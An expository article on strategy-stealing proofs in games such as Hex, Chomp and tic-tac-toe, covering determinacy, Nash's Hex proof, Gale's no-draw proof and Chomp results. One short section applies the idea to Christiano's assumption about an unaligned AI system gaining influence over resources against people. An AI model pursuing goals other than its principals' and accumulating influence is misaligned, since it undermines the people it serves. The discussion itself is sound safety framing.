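# Strategy-stealing arguments: from Hex and Chomp to competition between aligned and unaligned AI

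## Games, strategies and who can force a win

A strategy-stealing argument proves that, in a game where two players take turns, the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could adopt the same way of playing and win with it. The mathematician John Nash found the argument for the board game Hex in 1949, according to *Hex Can't End in a Draw* on the mathematics site Cut the Knot. Similar proofs cover Chomp, tic-tac-toe and many related games. In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the name for a claim about people and AI systems that compete for influence over the long-run future. The proofs for board games take only a few lines, but they rely on exact definitions of a game, a strategy and a forced win.

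### Games and strategies

The games in question are finite two-player games of perfect information. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, call them combinatorial games. Two players take turns changing a board according to fixed rules until they reach an end position, which settles the outcome. Perfect information means each player sees every earlier move before choosing the next one. There are no hidden cards, dice rolls or simultaneous moves.

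A game is finite if every play of it ends after a limited number of moves. Tic-tac-toe is finite because the board fills up. Chess is less clear, and Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes some disagreement over whether its rules force every game to end. In *On Zermelo's theorem*, Amir and Evstigneev (2016) count the third occurrence of a position as an automatic draw. Under that rule chess is finite, because the number of pieces and squares is limited and a long enough game must reach some position a third time.

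In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule that fixes a move for every position in which its owner could have to move, including positions that may never arise. Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* gives a small example, a version of Matching Pennies in which the players move in turn. The first player lays down a coin, heads or tails. The second player looks at it and lays down another. The first player wins if the coins match; otherwise the second player wins. The first player has two strategies, heads and tails. A strategy for the second player must cover both possible first moves, so the second player has four strategies: always heads, always tails, lay the same side, and lay the opposite side.

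"Lay the opposite side" is a winning strategy, meaning it wins whatever the opponent does. Amir and Evstigneev also use a weaker notion, the unbeatable strategy, which guarantees at least a draw. Every winning strategy is unbeatable, but in games that allow draws, an unbeatable strategy may not be a winning one.

Matching Pennies also shows why perfect information matters. If both players lay down their coins at once, the second player no longer sees the first player's coin before choosing, and neither player has a winning strategy. Whichever coin one player chooses, the other might choose the coin that beats it.

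### Working back from the end

Nobody can force a win in the simultaneous version, and the game has no draws. When players take turns and see every move, at least one of them can always force a win or a draw. A small game tree, a diagram of every way a game can go, shows why.

Suppose White moves first and can go left or right, then Black replies and the game ends. After left, Black can choose between a win for White and a draw. After right, Black can choose between a win for White and a win for Black.

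Working backwards from the endings gives the value of the game. If White has gone left, Black will prefer the draw to a loss, so going left is worth a draw. If White has gone right, Black will take the win, so going right is worth a loss to White. White therefore goes left, and the game is worth a draw. Each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. White's is to go left, and Black's is to take the draw after left and the win after right.

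If we change only the draw after left to a win for White, both of Black's replies to left lose, so White has a winning strategy that begins by going left.

The same procedure works on a tree of any size. Mark each end position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Then, whenever all the possible next positions from a position are marked, give that position the mark that is best for the player to move. Every play is finite, so the marks eventually reach the starting position. Suppose the starting position is marked "White wins". In any position with that mark, if White is to move, at least one move leads to another position with the same mark, and if Black is to move, every move does. White can therefore stay on positions marked "White wins" until the game ends, so White has a winning strategy. The same reasoning applies to Black. If the starting position is marked "draw", each player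 can avoid every position marked as a win for the other.

Every finite two-player game of perfect information is therefore determined: either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Game theorists call the procedure backward induction.

Backward induction can also find an actual winning strategy. In a game from Bonanno's textbook, two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 10, and whoever brings the running total to 100 or more wins. A player who has to move at 89 is in a losing position, because any choice leaves a total between 90 and 99, from which the opponent can reach 100. By the same reasoning, a player who has to move at 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 or 1 is also in a losing position. The first player can therefore win by opening with 1 and then answering each choice *n* with 11 − *n*.

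In one of the same book's exercises, the players instead choose numbers from 1 to 7 and race to 48. The lost totals are now 40, 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0, and the first player starts at 0. The second player answers each *n* with 8 − *n* and wins. So determinacy alone gives no advantage to moving first, and a proof that the second player cannot win has to use a specific property of the game.

Amir and Evstigneev prove the same result more briefly, without considering how anyone would find the strategy. They start from the statement that White has a first move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a next move such that, and so on to the end, White wins. If this is true, White has a winning strategy. If it is false, then for every first move by White, Black has a reply such that, for every next move by White, Black has a further reply, and so on to the end, and White does not win. Black then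 has an unbeatable strategy. So whenever one player lacks a winning strategy, the other can force at least a draw. Their version also covers games that end in numerical payoffs, where winning means getting more than the rival.

Textbooks usually name the result after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913, and many also credit him with backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found no backward induction in it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern seem to have given the first proof by that method in 1944. Schwalbe and Walker also correct a version of the theorem in which the first mover cannot lose, since Zermelo left open the possibility that Black can force a win.

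One of the three cases holds for chess, but nobody knows which, because the game tree is so large. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) illustrate its size with modest numbers of about 5 possible moves per turn and about 200 turns, which give 5<sup>200</sup> positions, a number with 140 digits.

### Proof by contradiction

Strategy-stealing arguments avoid having to search a large game tree by reasoning about a strategy that nobody has written down. They work by contradiction, assuming the opposite of the claim and deriving something impossible.

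The two players of a game cannot both have winning strategies. If they did, and each played theirs, White would win, because White's strategy wins against anything Black does, and Black would win for the same reason. The rules allow only one winner, so this is impossible. The proof does not establish which player lacks a winning strategy, and possibly both do.

The contradiction has to follow whatever the opponent does, and Zermelo got this wrong. He wanted to show that a player in a winning position never needs more moves to win than there are positions in the game. He argued that if White needed more, some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by making at its first occurrence the move made at the second. Thirteen years later, the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig pointed out that Zermelo had assumed Black would also reply as it had after the second occurrence, when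 Black was free to play differently. Another Hungarian, László Kalmár, soon proved that Zermelo's claim was nevertheless true.

### Hex, Chomp and tic-tac-toe

Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The classic size is 11 by 11, according to *Hex Information*, a page of the International Computer Games Association. Two opposite sides belong to Red and the other two to Blue, and the players take turns placing a piece of their own colour on any empty cell. The first player to join their two sides with an unbroken chain of their pieces wins.

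Chomp uses a rectangular bar of chocolate with a poisoned square in the top right corner. On each move, a player chooses any remaining square and eats it along with all the remaining squares below it, to its left, or both. The player who eats the poisoned square loses.

In tic-tac-toe, the players take turns marking the cells of a 3 by 3 grid. The first to mark all three cells of a row, column or diagonal wins. If the grid fills up without a winner, the game is a draw.

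### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of strategy-stealing often slide between these statements:

- The second player has no winning strategy.
- The first player can force at least a draw.
- The first player can force a win.

A strategy-stealing argument for a game like Hex or tic-tac-toe directly proves only that the second player has no winning strategy. Concluding that the first player can force at least a draw requires determinacy. This step is always valid in a finite game of perfect information, as Amir and Evstigneev's reasoning shows, but it can fail in other games. In Matching Pennies, where both players lay their coins at once, neither player has a winning strategy and neither can force even a draw.

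If a game has no draws, a first player who can force at least a draw can force a win. Hex and Chomp have no draws. In Chomp, someone must eventually eat the poisoned square. In Hex, a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, which requires a separate proof. Together with Nash's argument, this makes Hex a win for the first player. Tic-tac-toe allows draws, so from strategy stealing we can conclude only that the first player can force at least a draw. The first player cannot force a win, because the second player can force a draw too.

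Bodwin and Grossman make the same distinction for a large family of games that includes both Hex and tic-tac-toe. They show that the second player cannot force a win in any of these games. For the games where draws are impossible, they also conclude that the first player can force a win.

### People, AI systems and the same idea

Suppose people hold most of the world's money, computers, factories and land, while an AI system with its own aims holds a small part but is very good at gaining influence. People might still keep roughly the share they started with by using their resources the same way the AI uses its own, with the help of AI systems that work for them. This is the idea behind Christiano's post, though he states it more carefully. In the comments, he explained that he meant it as an assumption to use in arguments, for instance an argument that a certain AI design would lead to an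 acceptable outcome.

The proposal concerns competition between aligned and unaligned AI. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. This definition does not depend on skill, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes, and a highly capable AI can be unaligned. An AI can also be unaligned without being hostile to anyone, if it pursues goals other than those of the people it is supposed to serve.

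## Nash's proof that the first player wins Hex

Hex is determined and has no draws, so one player can force a win. Nash proved that the second player cannot. His proof relies on four facts about the game. Three are easy to see, but the fourth, that a full board always has exactly one winner, is harder to prove.

### Hein, Nash and the first publication

Two people invented Hex, a few years apart. Piet Hein, a Danish poet and scientist, came up with it in 1942 and called it Polygon. The newspaper *Politiken* introduced it to readers on 26 December and later printed puzzles for it. In *Piet Hein and John Nash*, the Danish mathematician Bjarne Toft describes a lecture Hein gave at Copenhagen University the same month. Hein wanted a game that was finite, hid nothing from the players and never ended in a draw. He also claimed it can be proved that the first player can win.

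John Nash arrived at the same game in 1948 or 1949, as a graduate student at Princeton. His version had pieces on the crossings of a square grid, with each crossing also connected to its neighbours along one diagonal. David Gale, another Princeton mathematician, contributed the hexagonal board in 1949, according to the chronology in Hayward and Toft's *a beautiful game from the war* (2019). Hein later doubted that Nash had found the game on his own, because Aage Bohr, a Danish physicist who knew it, had been at Princeton in the 1940s. Gardner, the columnist who made Hex famous, could not settle the matter and gave Nash the benefit of the doubt.

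Nash wrote up his results in *Some Games and Machines for Playing Them*, an internal RAND Corporation report from February 1952. *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) cites the report for two of the facts the proof needs, that Hex has no draws and that an extra coloured cell never harms the player who has that colour. It also cites the report for the conclusion that the first player has a winning strategy on every board with equal sides. Martin Gardner, who brought Hex to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column in 1957, credited the first-player win to Nash.

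In his 2008 book *Combinatorial Games: Tic-Tac-Toe Theory*, József Beck credits Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett with first publishing the method, in a 1963 paper on tic-tac-toe. That is reasonable if an internal report does not count as a publication.

### The game is finite

A Hex board with *n* cells along each side has *n*² cells. Each move permanently places a stone in an empty cell, so the game ends after at most *n*² moves. Both players also see the whole board, so Hex is determined.

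### A full board has exactly one winner

Toft splits this fact into two of Hein's ideas, that the players cannot both win and that they cannot both lose. Suppose Red owns the top and bottom of the board, and Blue owns the left and right.

Toft derives the first idea from the fact that no five countries on a map can all border one another. The four sides of the board count as countries, and everything outside them counts as a fifth. The outside borders all four sides, and neighbouring sides border each other at the corners of the board. A red chain would extend the top side until it bordered the bottom, and a blue chain would extend the left side until it bordered the right. If both chains existed, all five countries would border one another, which is impossible.

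The second idea is harder. Silva (2007), in *Mathematics and Games, a case study*, makes it plausible by comparing one player's stones to water and the other's to land. Either the water flows from one side of the board to the other, or a dam of land stops it, and the dam is a winning chain for the player whose stones are land.

The picture isn't a complete proof, although it is convincing. In an online discussion reprinted by Cut the Knot, Jonathan Welton objected to a version of it because the same reasoning would apply to a board of square cells, where the claim is false. In a 2×2 block with the top left and bottom right squares red and the other two blue, neither player has a chain if connected squares must share an edge, and both do if touching at a corner is enough.

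On a hexagonal board this can't happen, because at most three cells meet at any point. Gale's 1979 proof uses this fact directly. He colours the region outside the board to match its sides, so that the top and bottom regions are red and the left and right regions are blue. He then traces a path through the full board, starting at the top left corner, where the red top region meets the blue left region. The path follows the edges between cells, always with red on its left and blue on its right.

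When the walker reaches a point where three regions meet, it has just passed between a red region and a blue one, and the third region is straight ahead. Whether the third region is red or blue, the only other edge with red on one side and blue on the other runs between it and the region of the opposite color, so the walker has exactly one way to continue.

The walker also never returns to a point they have already visited. To do so, they would have to arrive by a third edge, and all three edges at that point would have to separate red from blue. But at least two of the three regions meeting there have the same colour, so the edge between them does not separate red from blue.

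The board has a finite number of edges, so the walk must end, and it can only end at another corner of the board. If the walker leaves at the bottom left, the red cells on their left form a chain from top to bottom, and Red has won. If they leave at the top right, the blue cells on their right form a chain from left to right, and Blue has won. They cannot leave at the bottom right, because blue would then be on their left. So at least one player has a chain.

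According to Toft, Hex works on any board where three regions meet at each corner, including one that looks like cracks in dried mud. He dates the first published proof that Hex has no draws to 1969, in a book by Anatole Beck (not József Beck, who made the argument about Hales and Jewett) and two co-authors. But John R. Pierce published a proof in 1961, in *Symbols, Signals, and Noise*.

Gale also showed that the fact that Hex has no draws is equivalent to a theorem in topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, if you move the points of a square continuously, without taking any of them outside the square, at least one point stays where it was. Silva sketches how to derive the theorem from Hex. Suppose every point moves at least some small distance *d* east, west, north or south. We lay a fine grid over the square and colour each crossing white if it moves east or west by at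 least *d*, and black otherwise. Because Hex has no draws, there is either a white chain from west to east or a black chain from north to south.

Suppose the chain is white. Its western end can't move west, since that would take it out of the square, so it moves east. For the same reason, its eastern end moves west. Somewhere along the chain, two neighbouring crossings must therefore move in opposite directions, each by at least *d*. This is impossible on a fine enough grid, because a continuous movement shifts points that are very close together by nearly the same amount. So for every positive *d*, some point moves less than *d*, and it follows that some point does not move at all.

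### A reflection swaps the players

Reflecting the board across its long diagonal, the line between the two sharp corners, swaps the top side with the left and the bottom side with the right, exchanging Red's sides with Blue's. Neighbouring cells stay neighbours, so connected chains stay connected.

The reflection sends the cell in row *r* and column *c* to the cell in row *c* and column *r*. Doing it twice puts every cell back where it started.

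Bodwin and Grossman define this kind of symmetry for games in which players claim elements of a set. A player wins by claiming every element of one of their winning sets. In Hex, for example, the cells of a chain between Red's two sides form a winning set for Red. The game is symmetric if some rearrangement of the elements turns the first player's winning sets into the second player's, as the reflection does in Hex. A board with unequal sides has no such reflection, because one player's sides are further apart than the other's.

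The players' aims are symmetric, but Red moves first, and the purpose of the proof is to show what advantage that gives.

### An extra stone never hurts

If Red has a winning chain, putting red stones in empty cells or replacing blue stones with red ones leaves that chain intact. So if Red has won, Red would also have won with more red stones on the board, a property called monotonicity.

In the middle of a game, the benefit of an extra stone is a little less obvious, because the stone takes up a cell where Red might have planned to play later. The proof includes a rule for this case.

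### Stealing the strategy

Suppose Red moves first and Blue has a winning strategy, which we can call S. S gives Blue a move in every position Blue could face. Red can use S too, with the help of a private board that Blue doesn't see:

1. Red plays a stone on any cell of the real board and draws a circle around it.
2. Blue replies.
3. Red copies the real board onto the private board, but leaves out the circled stone, reflects everything along the long diagonal and swaps the colours. After Blue's first reply, the private board has a single red stone on it. This is a position in which S gives a move for Blue.
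4. Red finds the move that S gives, reflects it back, and plays a red stone on that cell of the real board.
5. If the cell is the circled one, Red already has a stone there. Red then plays on any other empty cell instead, rubs out the old circle and circles the new stone.
6. Blue moves again, and Red goes back to step 3.

The circle device comes from *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, where Lagarias and Sleator needed careful bookkeeping for a version of Hex in which a player loses by completing a chain. It works just as well for ordinary Hex.

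Step 5 handles the case in which S prescribes a move on the cell the extra stone already occupies. Say Red opens in the centre, and some moves later S prescribes the centre. Red already has a stone there, so Red plays on any other empty cell. The centre stone now counts as the move S prescribed, and the new stone becomes the extra one.

After each of Red's turns, the real board matches the private board, except that it is reflected, its colours are swapped and it has one extra red stone. The private board shows a legal game in which one player follows S and the other makes Blue's moves. Blue can't play on the circled cell, because the extra stone fills it on the real board. S still wins, because it beats every opponent, including one who never plays on that cell.

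Eventually, the player who follows S completes a chain on the private board. On the real board this is a red chain, and the extra stone can't break it. Blue cannot have completed a chain first, because that chain would also have appeared on the private board, and S would have lost.

The real board might fill up while the private board still has one empty cell, the circled one. If Red, who follows S, is next to move on the private board, Red fills that cell and the two boards match exactly. If the opponent is next, they have to fill it, and Red must still win by following S, so Red's chain must already be there. In both cases, Red has a chain on the real board.

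So if Blue had a winning strategy, Red would have one too. The two players cannot both have one, so Blue has no winning strategy. Since Hex is determined, Red can force at least a draw, and since Hex has no draws, Red can force a win.

### Nobody steals anything

The proof assumes that Blue, the second player, has a winning strategy S, and this assumption turns out to be false. So despite the argument's name, Blue has no winning strategy for Red to steal by spying or by studying Blue's earlier games.

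Red has a method for turning any second-player strategy into a first-player strategy. The new strategy wins whenever the old one wins on the private board, so if the old one always won, the new one would too. But the method can't produce a winning strategy unless it starts with one, and the second player has no winning strategy.

The proof therefore shows that Red has a winning strategy but, as Henderson and Hayward put it, "reveals nothing about the nature of such a strategy". According to Silva, nobody had found a winning strategy for the usual 11×11 board as of 2007.

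### The 2×2 board

The smallest interesting board has four cells, with the second row half a cell to the right of the first:

```
A   B
  C   D
```

B and C are in the blunt corners of the board, and A and D are in the sharp corners. Every pair of cells touches except A and D. Red moves first and has to connect the top row to the bottom row. Blue has to connect the left column, A and C, to the right column, B and D.

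If Red opens on B, Red needs one more stone, on either C or D. Blue can take only one of them, so Red takes the other and wins. Opening on C works the same way, because Red can finish on either A or B.

If Red opens on A, the only cell in the bottom row that touches it is C. Blue takes C, which blocks Red and gives Blue a stone in the left column. Blue can now finish on either B or D, and Red can take only one of them, so Blue wins. If Red opens on D, Blue wins in the same way by taking B and then finishing on either A or C.

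So the first player can win, as Nash proved, but only by opening on B or C. In step 1 of the strategy-stealing argument, Red opens on any cell, but half of those openings lose.

This doesn't contradict the proof, as we can see by attempting the theft after a bad opening. Red opens on A and circles the stone, and Blue replies on C. Red leaves out the circled stone, reflects the board and swaps the colours. The reflection leaves A and D where they are and exchanges B and C, so Red's private board has a single red stone on B. To continue, Red needs a winning reply to an opening on B, but that opening wins for the first player, so there is no such reply to copy.

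The proof could let Red open anywhere only because it assumed that S has a winning reply to every opening, so step 1 is not advice about how to play. Gardner guessed in 1957 that every opening on the short diagonal, the line between the blunt corners, wins. On the 2×2 board, those openings are B and C. The guess is correct on every board up to 9×9, the largest size for which computers have solved every opening.

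Players usually offset the first player's advantage with a swap rule, also known as the pie rule. After the first move, the second player may choose to swap colours and take over the stone just played. On the 2×2 board, the second player can then always win by swapping if the first stone is on B or C and replying as above if it is on A or D. The second player can also win on every larger board, because each opening is either winning or losing and the second player can choose the winning side. The strategy-stealing argument no longer works because the second player's strategy may include a swap, which the first player can never make.

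### Which step uses which fact

| Step in the proof | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Either Red can force a win, Blue can force a win, or both can force at least a draw | The game is finite, and both players see the whole board |
| Red can use a strategy meant for Blue | The reflection swaps the players' sides and keeps neighbouring cells together |
| Red can open anywhere, and can play anywhere when the circled cell comes up | An extra stone never hurts |
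| Red and Blue cannot both have winning strategies | A game has only one winner |
| If Red can force at least a draw, Red can force a win | A full board always has a winner |

Only the last row depends on Gale's walk around the board.

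## Chomp: taking the opponent's best reply

In the strategy-stealing argument for Hex, the first player can open anywhere because an extra stone never hurts. Chomp has no such safe move, because both players eat from the same bar and each bite removes squares for both. The first player can still force a win on every bar with more than one square, but in the proof they steal a single move instead of a whole strategy.

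The Dutch mathematician Fred Schuh published the game in 1952 with numbers instead of chocolate. In his game of divisors, the players start with all the divisors of some number. On each move, a player takes one of the remaining divisors together with all its remaining multiples, and whoever takes 1 loses. David Gale, who later proved that Hex has no draws, reinvented the game as a chocolate bar in a 1974 paper, *A curious Nim-type game*, and Martin Gardner gave it the name Chomp. As Andries Brouwer's web page *The game of Chomp* explains, a rectangular bar is Schuh's game for a number with two different prime factors. For 36, which is 2² × 3², the divisors form a 3×3 bar:

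```
 4    2    1
12    6    3
36   18    9
```

The poisoned square is 1. Each step to the left doubles the number, and each step down triples it, so eating a square and everything below it and to its left is the same as taking a divisor and all its multiples.

### The corner bite

The bottom-left corner, farthest from the poison, has nothing below it or to its left, so a player can eat just that square. Any other bite also eats the corner if it is still there.

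If biting the corner opposite the poisoned square is a winning opening, the first player can win by playing it. If it isn't, the opponent has a winning reply, because Chomp is determined and has no draws. Call the square bitten in that reply *x*. Biting *x* also removes the corner, so the bar ends up the same whether the players eat the corner and then *x*, or only *x*. The first player can therefore open with *x*, which leaves the opponent in the losing position that the first player would have faced.

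So the first player has a winning opening on every bar except the single poisoned square. The argument only requires considering what would happen after the corner bite, without playing it.

In Chomp, both players have the same moves available in any position. Fenner and Rogers (2015), in *Combinatorial Game Complexity*, call such games impartial. A stolen strategy therefore does not have to be reflected, as it does in Hex. A losing position is losing for whichever player has to move, so the first player only needs to leave the opponent in one.

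### The 3×3 bar

On the bar above, opening with the corner means taking 36. The opponent can reply with 6, which also eats 12 and 18. This leaves an L with the poison at the bend and two squares in each arm:

```
 4    2    1
           3
           9
```

The first player must now shorten one arm or eat the poison. Whenever they shorten an arm, the opponent shortens the other by the same amount. Eventually both arms are gone and the first player has to take 1.

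So the corner bite loses, and the reply that beats it is 6. If the first player opens with 6 instead, the bite eats 36 along with 12 and 18, and it leaves the same L for the opponent. Every other opening on this bar loses:

| Opening | What it leaves | Opponent's winning reply |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Everything except the corner | 6 |
| 12 | Rows of 3, 2 and 2 | 6 |
| 18 | Rows of 3, 3 and 1 | 6 |
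| 4 | Three rows of 2 | 18 |
| 9 | Two rows of 3 | 12 |
| 2 | A single column of 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A single row of 3 | 2 |
| 6 | The L with equal arms | None |

An opening can lose in Hex too, as A and D do on the 2×2 board, but only because it wastes a turn. In Chomp, an extra bite can hurt the player who takes it. Suppose a player has just left the L with equal arms and must bite again before the opponent moves. Unless they eat the poison, they make the arms unequal, and the opponent evens them up and wins.

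The same thing happens in every game of Chomp. A position is lost if the player to move loses against best play. A bite wins exactly when it leaves a lost position, and every bite from a lost position leaves one that the opponent can win. So one bite never leads from one lost position to another, and a player who made a winning bite and then bit again would always give up the win.

### Bars with a known strategy

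On a bar with one row, the first player eats everything except the poison. On a square bar with at least two rows, the first player bites the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves an L, and then copies each of the opponent's bites on the other arm, as on the 3×3 bar. On a non-square bar with at least two rows and two columns, this opening loses because it leaves arms of different lengths. The opponent can trim the longer arm to match the shorter one and then copy the first player's bites.

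On a bar with two rows, the corner bite itself wins. It leaves a top row of *k* squares and a bottom row of *k* − 1, and the first player can restore this difference of one after every reply:

- If the opponent bites the bottom row and leaves *j* squares in it, the first player cuts the top row to *j* + 1.
- If the opponent bites the top row and leaves *j* squares in it, the bite also cuts the bottom row to *j*. The first player then eats the last square of the bottom row, which leaves *j* and *j* − 1.

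Every bite shrinks the bar, until only the poisoned square in the top row is left and the opponent has to eat it. Schuh and Gale both gave the strategies for two-row and square bars.

### How many openings win

Strategy stealing also limits which openings can win. If one bite contains another, they cannot both be winning openings. If the larger bite wins, the opponent can answer the smaller one with it, leaving the same position as if the larger bite had been played first. That position is lost for the player to move, so the smaller bite is not a winning opening.

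On a bar with at least two rows and two columns, a first bite that removes exactly the top row or exactly the right-hand column never wins. It leaves a smaller rectangle, and by the strategy-stealing argument the opponent, who moves next, can win from any rectangle larger than the poisoned square alone. If the rectangle is a single row or column, the opponent wins by eating everything but the poisoned square.

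Gale reported in 1974 that every three-row bar with up to 100 columns has exactly one winning opening, and he asked whether this is true of all bars. Brouwer's page extends the three-row check to 130,000 columns. In *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, Sheiner (2026) proved that three-row bars with any number of columns have exactly one winning opening, and verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

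Sheiner first uses strategy stealing to rule out winning openings in the top row, which leaves two kinds of opening. A bite in the second row shortens the lower two rows to the same length, and a bite in the third row shortens only that row. Of two bites in the same row, one contains the other, so at most one opening of each kind can win. The difficult part is to show that no bar has a winning opening of both kinds.

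Even with exactly one winning opening, there is no obvious pattern to where it is:

| Columns | Rows left by the winning opening |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 3 |
| 6 | 6, 3, 3 |
| 7 | 7, 7, 4 |
| 8 | 8, 4, 4 |

For three-row bars with up to 130,000 columns, the winning bite is in the third row for 53,847 bars (about 41%) and in the second row for the rest. For four rows, *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (Garg, 2026) lists all 961,619,972 lost positions with up to 3,000 columns. These positions fall into two families with different typical proportions, but Garg found no rule for which widths belong to which family.

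The answer to Gale's general question is no. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs and M. Beeler of MIT discovered that a bar can have more than one winning opening. The smallest known example has 8 rows and 10 columns, and its winning bites are at row 4, column 9 and at row 5, column 6, counting from the poisoned square. Neither bite contains the other, as the argument above requires.

Ekhad and Zeilberger later pledged a $100 donation for a bar with at least three winning openings. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, reports one with 10 rows and 42 columns. Its winning bites are at row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The search covered every bar up to 19×19 and longer bars with four to ten rows, and also found 18 bars with exactly two winning openings. A language model wrote all the code, so the result depends on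 how well Padhi checked it. His programs reproduced the known answer for the 8×10 bar, and a separately written program confirmed the three openings.

Padhi also proves that a square bar always has an odd number of winning openings. Reflecting the bar across the diagonal through the poison turns winning bites into winning bites, so the winning bites off the diagonal come in pairs. Of any two bites on the diagonal, one contains the other, so at most one can win, and we already know that the one next to the poison does.

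In a second challenge, Ekhad and Zeilberger pledged $500 for finding all the winning openings on a 1001 by 1003 bar. The strategy-stealing argument proves that at least one exists. Padhi could not find any, and he considers the problem out of reach for his methods because there are about a million possible openings and far too many positions to search.

### Poset games with a least element

The proof for Chomp does not depend on the rectangular shape of the bar. All it needs is a move that every reply contains.

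A partially ordered set, or poset, is a set in which some elements are below others. If *a* is below *b* and *b* is below *c*, then *a* is below *c*. Two elements may be incomparable, with neither below the other. In a poset game, the players take turns removing an element together with everything below it, and a player who has nothing left to remove loses. Chomp becomes a poset game if we leave out the poisoned square and count one square as below another when it is neither higher nor further right. The player who faces an empty poset would have had to eat the poisoned square.

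The corner is the least element of this poset, below every other element. Bodwin and Grossman point out that the first player wins every poset game with a least element, for the same reason as in Chomp. Removing the least element takes nothing else away, and any reply would have removed it too if played first. They also show that finding the winning move is computationally hard in general.

Fenner and Rogers prove a slightly more general result, which needs only an element *x* comparable with every other element. If a player opens by removing *x*, only elements above *x* remain, so any reply, played as the opening instead, would also have removed *x* and everything below it. The winning opening must therefore be *x* or something above it. When *x* is the least element, this rules out no openings.

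Gale and Abraham Neyman studied an example played on the subsets of a set with *n* elements instead of a chocolate bar. The players take turns naming a subset, which is removed along with every subset that contains it. Whoever has to name the empty set loses. The full set corresponds to the corner of the bar, because every move removes it.

Gale and Neyman conjectured that naming the full set is always a winning opening. This is true for *n* up to 6, but Brouwer and J. Daniel Christensen found that it fails for *n* = 7, where the opponent can answer the full set with a four-element subset and win. As in Chomp, the first player can win by naming that subset first.

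If a poset has no least element, the second player may be able to win. The simplest case is two separate chains of equal length, where the second player answers each move by making the same move on the other chain. This is the L-shaped Chomp position with equal arms, with the poisoned square removed.

### A bar with no corner

Suppose a bar has two rows that start at the poisoned end on the right and extend left forever. Each bite removes infinitely many squares, but the rules are the same. According to Huddleston and Shurman's *Transfinite Chomp*, the second player wins on this bar.

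The second player can use the first player's strategy from the finite two-row bar. There are two kinds of opening, apart from eating the poison:

- The first player bites the top row, which leaves *k* squares in each row. The second player eats the last square of the bottom row, leaving *k* and *k* − 1.
- The first player bites the bottom row, which leaves *k* − 1 squares in it and an infinite top row. The second player cuts the top row to *k*, again leaving *k* and *k* − 1.

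The bar is now finite, and the first player has to move from a position we already know is lost. The second player keeps restoring the difference of one until the first player eats the poison.

The strategy-stealing argument fails here because this bar has no corner. Whichever square a player bites in the bottom row, there is another further left, and biting that one would have removed less. So no bite is contained in every other bite.

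Stealing the second player's reply can fail. Suppose the first player opens by cutting the bottom row to 4 squares, and the second player replies by cutting the top row to 5. If the first player had opened with that reply, both rows would have 5 squares, because the bite leaves the fifth square of the bottom row. The second player would then eat that square and go on to win.

The first player can still win on a bar with no corner opposite the poison, but the proof needs a different argument. If the bar has infinitely many rows and columns, the first player can bite the square diagonally next to the poison, leaving an L with two infinite arms. The first player then copies each bite on the other arm, just as on a finite square bar. Gale offered $200 for determining whether the first player also wins on a three-dimensional block that is infinite in all three directions.

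## Tic-tac-toe and its relatives: when the proof guarantees only a draw

Unlike Hex and Chomp, tic-tac-toe can end in a draw, so the strategy-stealing argument shows only that either the first player can force a win or both players can force a draw.

### The proof for Maker-Maker games

In a Maker-Maker game, two players, X and O, take turns claiming elements of a set, with X going first. Whoever first owns every element of a winning set wins. If the elements run out before that happens, the game is a draw. In tic-tac-toe, the elements are the nine cells and the winning sets are the eight lines.

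Hex is symmetric in Bodwin and Grossman's sense because a reflection swaps the players' winning sets. Tic-tac-toe is also symmetric in this sense, without moving any squares, because both players have the same winning sets.

*Positional Games* (Krivelevich, 2014), a survey of the field, shows that the proof for Hex also works in every finite game where both players have the same winning sets. X opens anywhere, then ignores that move and follows O's supposed winning strategy. Red does the same in Hex, but there the strategy must be reflected across the board.

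Here X also has to finish first, because both players could complete a winning set if play continued. The stolen strategy completes a winning set for X before O completes one, and X's extra element can't delay this. Both players would then have winning strategies, which is impossible.

Krivelevich suggests this may be the most powerful single result about such games, but also calls it "rather useless" because it doesn't tell X how to play. If the board can fill up without a winner, X might still be able to force a win, but we need another argument to find out.

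### From 3×3 to gomoku

Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw, and checking the cases is essentially the only way to prove it. Larger square boards are also draws if a player needs a full row, column or diagonal. On a 2×2 board, any two cells form a line, so X wins on X's second move.

Extra dimensions help X because they add lines faster than O can block them. A board with side *n* in *d* dimensions has ((*n* + 2)<sup>*d*</sup> − *n*<sup>*d*</sup>)/2 lines. If we surround the board with a shell one cell thick and extend every line into it, each line has one shell cell at each end, and each shell cell is the end of exactly one line. The shell therefore has twice as many cells as the board has lines. The formula gives 8 lines for the 3×3 board and 49 for the 3×3×3 cube.

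On the 3×3×3 cube, X can win in four moves:

1. X takes the centre of the cube.
2. O takes some cell. X imagines the cube turned so that O's cell is neither in the bottom layer nor in the middle of the top layer.
3. X takes the middle of the top layer, threatening to complete the line straight down through the centre. O has to block by taking the middle of the bottom layer.
4. X takes another cell in the top layer, on a line through its middle that avoids O's cell. X now threatens to complete that line, and also the line that runs through the centre of the cube to the bottom layer.

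O can block only one of these lines. O's two cells don't lie on a common line, so O can't win first, and X completes a line on the next move.

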